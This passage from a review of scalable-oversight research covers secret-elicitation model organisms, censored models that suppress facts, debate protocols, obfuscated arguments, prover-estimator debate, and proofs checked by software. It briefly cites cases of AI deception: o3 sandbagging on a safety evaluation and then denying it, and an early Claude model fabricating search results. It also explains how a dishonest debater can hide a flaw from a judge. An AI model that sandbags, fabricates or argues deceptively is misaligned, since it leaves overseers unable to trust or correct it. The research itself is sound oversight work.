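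Cywiński and colleagues encountered this problem in their own work. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) introduced the forbidden-word model and recovered the word both with and without access to the model's internals. For the first draft of their later paper, they trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations, which they say made reading the activations "unrealistically effective" for the word. For the revised version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret-related conversation. The low success rates on direct questions about the word come from these revised models.

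Mixing in unrelated data does not reliably hide a secret, though. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

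Szablewski and colleagues found that less artificial training methods usually made quirks harder to find. One method added the quirk to the data for a stage of the model's original training. Another trained a new model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3 percent of the time in models trained on another model's answers, compared with 41.1 percent in models trained on the quirk directly. The researchers expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be even harder to detect, but they did not test this.

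Narrow training can also make a secret harder to find by damaging the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that decide whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. The original developers had trained them to answer only "yes" or "no", so one model gave no explanation when asked for its reasons. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models with a method that compares better and worse answers. The logit lens became most useful in the models whose general ability recovered most.

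They advise against adding chat data indiscriminately, whereas Minder and colleagues had recommended mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Wang and colleagues instead suggest averaging the trained model with the original:

new weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trained weights

Here *q* is between 0 and 1. A lower value keeps the model closer to normal but weakens the behavior the experimenter wanted to install.

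The results of the earlier "Bob" experiments also depended on training details. For Mistral 7B, using ten or more wordings for the questions instead of one lowered the average share recovered from 0.63 to 0.41, but the best probe's share fell only from 0.87 to 0.83.

### Facts that released models suppress

Researchers can also avoid these distortions by studying secrets they did not create. Several Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive subjects. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3 models often make false statements about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests but occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge.

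Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 test questions on 12 subjects and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it more often than contradicted it. By default, the smaller of their two main models revealed 26 percent of the facts. After training on examples of honesty that didn't concern the censored subjects, it revealed 73 percent, so the facts must have already been in the model.

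Two methods that required no training also worked well. In one, the prompt included 16 truthful answers to other questions. In the other, the model continued a script in which a censored AI avoids a question and an "Unbiased AI" then answers it. Both also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, though no method eliminated false answers.

Having the model write the user's turn was the best method for finding the hidden instruction and the gender, but here it made answers less honest than simply asking. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words, while the larger one usually went on to write a censored reply. Success with constructed secrets was therefore a poor guide to choosing a method here.

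Detecting false answers was easier than preventing them. When the researchers showed a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, the model judged whether the answer was true almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. They also trained probes on statements about unrelated subjects, with each statement appearing once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. These probes did nearly as well for the smaller model, but worse for the larger one. The results support the finding by Mallen and colleagues that a model can represent a truth it does not state, with evidence from models that outside developers had trained for public use.

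The test is only partly natural. The models learned the facts in ordinary training, but developers deliberately trained them to suppress those facts. Some methods may have worked only by disrupting that suppression, since even filling the prompt with random chat examples made answers more honest. The researchers also favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, and they expect that a method for removing refusals would have performed much better on those refused questions. The auditor's ignorance is still artificial, because anyone with access to uncensored sources can look up the facts.

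### Secrets that fit in a sentence

A person would immediately understand any of these secrets if told. But a superhuman model might know things it could not easily explain, perhaps because they depend on concepts people lack.

Several of the successful methods rely on the secret being simple. Prefilling works because the secret fits after the words "My secret is:". The logit lens produces single words, which is useful if the secret is "gold" but much less so if it is the reason a complicated plan will fail. Cywiński and colleagues found lists of words more effective overall than descriptions of features, and attribute this to the discrete nature of the secrets they used.

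This limitation may affect probes less because using them doesn't require putting the knowledge into words. Mallen and colleagues suggest training a probe on code whose security people can check, then using it on harder code. An overseer could refuse to run a program the probe flagged, even without understanding the program's flaw. But the evidence that probes work on harder questions comes from questions people can answer. In the addition problems, for example, a question counted as hard if the smaller of the two numbers was large, and anyone with a calculator could check it. On questions nobody can answer, an overseer could not tell directly whether a probe was tracking the truth or only what people would believe.

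But many secrets that matter for oversight are simple. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. Casademunt and colleagues mention an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 that made up a report of search results, knowing that the user could not check it. An overseer who learned either fact would understand it at once, so the hard part is suspecting that something is wrong and getting an honest answer. Simple constructed secrets can test both, as long as the auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of secret to look for.

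## Which gaps resemble those a superhuman model would create

A model that surpassed people at most intellectual work would have several advantages over its overseers at once, and each artificial gap reproduces only some of them. The table answers the same six questions for each kind of gap. Its last row is a guess about people overseeing a superhuman model.

| Source of the gap | Would more time close it? | Could the judge follow the decisive step if shown it? | Does the judge know what is missing? | Does the model's advantage span many skills? | Has the model trained against this judge? | Whose falsehood is it? |
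|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Mostly | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely | Usually assigned |
| Hidden or invented text | No | Yes | Roughly | No | Rarely | Usually assigned |
| Lack of expertise | Only with long study | Often | Often not | Partly | No | Assigned or the model's own |
| Withheld tools | Sometimes | Yes | Usually | No | No | Usually assigned |
| Weaker model as judge | Partly | Not always | Often not | Yes | Sometimes | Assigned or the model's own |
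| Trained-in secret | No | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | Trained in |
| Superhuman model | Not always | Perhaps not | Often not | Yes | Probably | The model's own |

A weaker model judging a stronger one comes closest to the last row, followed by lay people judging specialist claims. Several entries are debatable, though.

### Disputed entries

A weak model and a human overseer may both fail to follow a decisive step, but for different reasons. In the logic debates that Kenton and colleagues read, the judge made mistakes with steps that any adult could follow. A person overseeing a superhuman model would more likely fail because the step depends on an unfamiliar concept. Training in logic might fix the weak judge's mistakes but not help the person.

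In the experiments on scientific claims, lay people could usually follow the decisive step, such as the fact that Concorde carried passengers, but this depends on the questions. In *Debate update*, their 2020 account of debates between people, Barnes and Christiano argue that many expert judgments have no such step. An expert may be justified in being 90 percent confident of an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check throughout. The expert's own argument is short because it uses specialist concepts, which the expert may trust because of long experience. Experimenters could therefore make lay judges a closer match for real overseers by choosing questions that require such judgments.

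Whether more time would let overseers close a real gap depends on how far ahead the model is. If Shlegeris is right that early dangerous systems will be only modestly smarter than people, judges working under time limits resemble the first overseers who will need help, though they may not resemble later ones.

The importance of training against the judge depends on what the oversight is for. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues distinguish a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy from a check that catches false statements while the model is in use. If the judge's verdicts supply the training reward, the model is trained against the judge. A developer who only wants a check could keep some reviewers' verdicts out of training. Experiments with untrained debaters are more informative about checks than about training methods.

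### From a constructed gap to a real one

Suppose that debate raises the accuracy of judges who cannot read a story. Five premises lead from that result to the conclusion that debate would help people oversee a superhuman model:

1. The debate itself caused the improvement. The excerpts may deserve the credit instead, as they seemed to when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.
2. The handicapped judge makes mistakes for the same reasons as a real overseer. But an experimenter can give the story back, whereas nobody can simply hand over an understanding of advanced biology. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Both rates have to come from the particular application, so rates measured on stories would not carry over to drug trials.
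3. The model uses its advantage as fully as a superhuman model would. Most of the debaters had learned to be honest and had never trained to win debates. A model rewarded for convincing a particular judge could discover weaknesses that an instruction to be persuasive does not bring out.
4. The benefit survives as the gap grows. It may instead disappear abruptly, because judges below some level of ability gain nothing from debate. Nobody knows where people would stand in relation to a superhuman debater.
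5. Questions with known answers resemble questions without them. Yet a question usually gets an answer key because somebody could justify the answer in a form that others could check. Questions beyond human ability may have no justification of that kind.

Better experiments can address the first four objections. Researchers can give unaided judges the same quotations, choose judges who lack understanding as well as information, train the debaters, and vary the size of the gap. The fifth objection is harder to address because any experiment with an answer key is limited to questions with known answers.

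### Choosing among imperfect gaps

Researchers disagree about which gap to create, partly because their experiments have different goals. Hiding information from the judge was practical when no model was far ahead of a competent judge, but that reason is now much weaker. Hiding a text is still a simple way to run a first test of a new procedure, and the experimenter can easily remove the handicap.

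Kenton and colleagues want gaps that span several capabilities, as the gap with a superhuman model probably would. Carro and colleagues followed this advice by picking a debater that outscored the judges on general benchmarks. They argue that this also captures differences in persuasive skill, which an experimenter would miss by withholding only a document, a tool or the chance to reason step by step from the judge. They acknowledge that benchmark scores are a limited measure. If debate fails, the experimenter also can't easily tell which of the judge's weaknesses caused the failure.

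Combining several imperfect gaps might offset each one's defects. The closest example is the nine-task study by Kenton and colleagues, which tested the same procedures with hidden texts and with weaker judges. If debate had clearly helped in both settings, neither the ease of finding quotations nor the quirks of weak models could have explained the whole result.

This reasoning works only if the gaps have different defects. Most experiments in the table assign the model a falsehood to argue for and use a model that has not been trained against the judge, so repeating a result across them doesn't address either weakness. A more useful combination would have lay judges evaluate debaters trained to persuade people like them, on questions the model itself gets wrong.

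*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests checking its two conditions for successful debate before deploying it. These are a better critic and a judge who verifies the critic's claims. The check could spare researchers many debates that wouldn't help, but it requires known answers. A developer would have to run it on questions people can already settle and hope that the critic stays better and the judge keeps verifying claims on harder ones.

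### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In nearly every constructed gap, a judge could follow the decisive step if somebody pointed it out. Debate depends on a debater being able to point it out, but Barnes and Christiano found that even an honest debater who knows the other side is wrong may be unable to. They had people debate physics questions, including ones about an iceberg and a ball on a string. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate, and the honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being false. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

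The simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. An honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater replies that it has no factor below some value and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number, and no known method does that efficiently on an ordinary computer.

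The honest debater can challenge one of the two ranges at random, and the dishonest debater can then split that range in the same way. If the starting range contains a single factor, the chance that the challenged range still contains it is one half after the first split and 1 in 1,024 after the tenth. A judge who examines the final range will almost always find no factor in it, as the dishonest debater claimed. The dishonest debater can also claim that there is an error somewhere in the proof behind the honest debater's test.

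Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that the proof of the test is much easier to check than the search for factors. The physics arguments had no such difference to point out. To build one, a debater picks a plausible subclaim that might be true or false but would support the desired answer, argues for it, then does the same again. Eventually the argument rests on many claims whose truth neither debater has worked out.

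Honest arguments can look equally fragile. In one example, an honest argument had reached about 30 steps with less than half written out. To side with the honest debater on a step, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure. If a conclusion needs 60 steps and errors are independent, a judge who is 99 percent sure of each step can be only about 55 percent sure of the conclusion (0.99⁶⁰).

A model may not be able to write out every step of its reasoning for people to inspect. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own reasoning can be short while the version people could judge is too long for the model to produce. The original theory of debate avoided this problem by assuming debaters of unlimited ability, who could always find any flaw in an argument.

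Debates with short, checkable quotations cannot reproduce the problem of obfuscated arguments. Both debaters have read the same story of about 5,000 words, and software checks each quotation immediately. A transcript of at most 900 words has too few steps to hide an error from an opponent who can reread all of it. Michael and colleagues could often name the evidence or argument that would have rescued a failed debate, but nobody could do that for an obfuscated argument. Questions about a story's mood are a partial exception, but there the difficulty is weighing scattered evidence rather than finding a false step.

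Other artificial gaps are not much more like the one a superhuman model would create. Three rounds of 100 words about supersonic aircraft are too short to hide anything in, and a secret trained into a model is a single fact. Programming contests are the closest match, since a program may contain a bug that neither its author nor its critic can find, while hidden tests still show that the program is wrong. However, the models in those experiments were trying to write correct programs, and a model trying to hide a flaw would be a harder test.

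### What prover-estimator debate assumes

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One model, the prover, makes a claim and defends it. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
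3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim down in turn, and the process repeats until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Rewards are larger in later rounds, so an honest prover that loses points early can recover them when the estimator's mistake becomes apparent.

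Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover will usually pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little by lying.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The reviewer may be sure that it has bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either. The reviewer had to find a bug to win under the older rules, but now low confidence in the program is enough, and the programmer has to supply convincing evidence, such as thorough tests.

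An honest prover can win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims barely affect the conclusion. In the main theorem, errors smaller than *ε* in the subclaims' probabilities must change the conclusion's probability by less than *ε*/2. An argument whose conclusion requires ten independent steps to all be true fails this requirement, because lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99 percent lowers the conclusion's probability to about 90 percent.

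Independent evidence can make an argument stable. If each of three independent pieces of evidence has a 10 percent chance of being misleading, a majority will be misleading only 2.8 percent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But if all three come from the same faulty source, the figure stays at 10 percent. The protocol does not check for independence, so somebody must establish it some other way. Brown-Cohen and Irving do not settle whether a human judge could do this reliably.

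An unstable argument may prevent an honest prover from winning with a true answer, but it does not by itself reward a dishonest one. However, if the prover relies on supposedly independent evidence to make the argument stable, mistaken assumptions about independence can make the result unsafe.

The theory also makes several demands on the participants:

- The honest prover must be able to answer correctly every subclaim it uses.
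- The estimator must have abilities similar to the prover's. In a reply to a reader, Irving said that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator could not defend against. The estimator's computing cost also contains a factor of 4 to the power of the number of subclaims per round, which is 1,024 for five subclaims and about a million for ten.
- The person who judges the final claim must be reliable. Irving described systematic human bias as a big issue that needs more work.
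- Training must lead both models to the strategies that the theory describes.

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's view of the problem much. The stability requirement excludes proofs and other arguments in which errors accumulate. Barnes also did not think the protocol solved the original examples, but acknowledged that the honest debaters in 2020 may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

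In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to use this protocol to train Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on QuALITY stories. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 percent, the prover hardly changed, and subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. This shows that the training is difficult with small models. The experiment did not measure resistance to obfuscation, because Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow and did not test hidden flaws.

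A test of that kind matters for practical plans because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among its premises. Irving said that the oversight experiments since the original paper had lacked the power to detect the problem. Barnes called for well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and for a standard of very high reliability instead of a statistically significant improvement over a baseline. The best results with human judges, at 84 to 88 percent, would not meet that standard.

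Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, proposed constructing a gap by letting the debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook proof. The debaters argue about whether the proof uses a particular theorem, and the judge decides. They would have to argue without quoting the proof, because a verified quotation would settle the matter at once. The dishonest debater can describe a different but valid proof, so the honest one has to argue about which approach is more natural. It is unclear what independent evidence would look like on such a question, which makes it a useful test of how often stable arguments exist.

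### Proofs that software has checked

Researchers may no longer need to construct gaps in mathematics. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that an internal model had proved. One disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture, a well-known problem about infinite groups. The model also wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. Specialists had not found these proofs, but the answers are now known, so the results provide both a real gap and ground truth.

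Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the results, which came from their own review project. The assessments contain no surviving confirmed error in a main result. Two cases show what checking such work involves:

- A reviewer reported an apparent error in a proof about quantum games. The conversion of the PDF to text had dropped a bar over a symbol, turning the probability of failure into the probability of success. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, and the reviewers withdrew it after checking the original.
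- Two reviewers disagreed about a proof in geometry. One asked for minor revisions. The other found several passages too compressed to verify independently and asked for major ones.

Software had already accepted a formal version of the geometry proof, but a specialist still could not fully verify the written one. Oversight researchers want to study this sort of gap. But the record cannot measure how well people detect errors, because if all ten results are correct, a reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have a perfect score. The reviewers also knew that formal proofs existed.

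First Proof provides a better mixture of right and wrong answers. The project tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), 30 experts graded 39 solutions from four systems without knowing which system wrote each one. Every solution had at least two referees. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

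The referees often found that solutions treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Some solutions appealed to "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. A judge impressed by the careful parts might miss the omission. The experts' verdicts were the standard of correctness, so Abouzaid and colleagues could not measure how often the experts were wrong. Because people had already solved all ten problems, the systems were not necessarily ahead of them.

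Expert approval is an imperfect standard. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the project's earlier set of problems, notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Sienicki and Sienicki report that one of OpenAI's attempts initially seemed likely to be correct, until criticism from experts and others led to a reassessment.

No published study appears to have tested debate or a similar procedure with human judges on questions beyond specialists' abilities, using machine-checked proofs as the answer key. A study could use a conjecture that a model has settled but whose answer has not been announced. One debater would argue that the conjecture is true and another that it is false, and specialists would commit to a verdict before seeing the formal proof. Other specialists would judge without a debate, as a baseline.

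Asking judges to evaluate whole proofs would be harder, because the experiment would also need faulty proofs. A proof that fails to check in Lean is not necessarily wrong, since its translation may be incomplete. To confirm that a proof is faulty, researchers would want a machine-checked refutation of a particular step.

Even a machine-checked answer key needs some human oversight. Lean checks that a conclusion follows from a formal statement's assumptions, but it doesn't check that the statement means what its authors intended. A program can also contain a placeholder that tells Lean to accept a result without proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 accepted proofs for this reason.

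*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) shows how easily people make mistakes when translating theorems into formal statements. Its developers wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 theorems by hand. AI models then found errors in 11 of them, and found that in seven other cases the original paper had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false. The developers confirmed and fixed the errors. Experimenters could test oversight directly by giving other mathematicians the uncorrected statements and measuring how many of the 11 errors they find with and without help from a model.

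Constructed gaps would still be better than such experiments for finding out why a procedure works. When specialists fail to follow a proof, researchers cannot remove the handicap and test them again, as they can with a constructed gap.

### Why mathematics may not represent the rest

Mathematics offers real gaps with known answers because it has an unusually good way to check answers. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which concerns university mathematics, argues that supervising AI takes little skill where an easy check exists and a great deal where AI's errors are hardest to see. Someone who can check a proof in Lean has much less need for a debate about it. But the overseers who most need help work on questions that no software can settle, such as whether a research plan is sound or a policy is wise.

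Training may also make models' errors in mathematics different from their errors in other fields. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that training in fields without automatic checks relies heavily on ratings from human experts or other models. Training on a tired reviewer's ratings gives a model an incentive to learn what that reviewer overlooks, while rewarding it for correct proofs gives it little incentive to do so. Specialists might therefore detect false proofs fairly well but still be easy to mislead about a business plan.

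Arguments in mathematics and medicine also differ in structure. One false step can invalidate a proof, so proofs tend to lack the stability that prover-estimator debate requires. Many empirical conclusions rest on several studies, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that researchers routinely test whether a conclusion survives when they leave out any one study. Medicine may therefore have more stable arguments but fewer certain answers for scoring the protocol. The protocol's success or failure in mathematics would be an uncertain guide to how well it would work in medicine.

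Partial knowledge can supply some ground truth outside mathematics. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that span several fields, so that no single expert can answer them. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be able to rule out heart disease. For each question, the researchers pick one of the *K* options at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct. Among the questions where the specialist says no, let *q* be the share on which the model avoided the rejected option. The model's accuracy is then estimated as

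accuracy = (*K* − 1) × *q* − (*K* − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the rejected option 90 percent of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent. At that accuracy, this method needs nearly four times as many questions to be as precise as an estimate from ordinary answer labels.

The same formula could score a judge's verdicts after a debate on questions that no individual can answer. It assumes that specialists reliably reject wrong options and that the correct answer is among the options. It also gives only an average, so researchers could learn that debate had raised judges' accuracy from 60 to 70 percent without knowing which verdicts were right on most of the questions.
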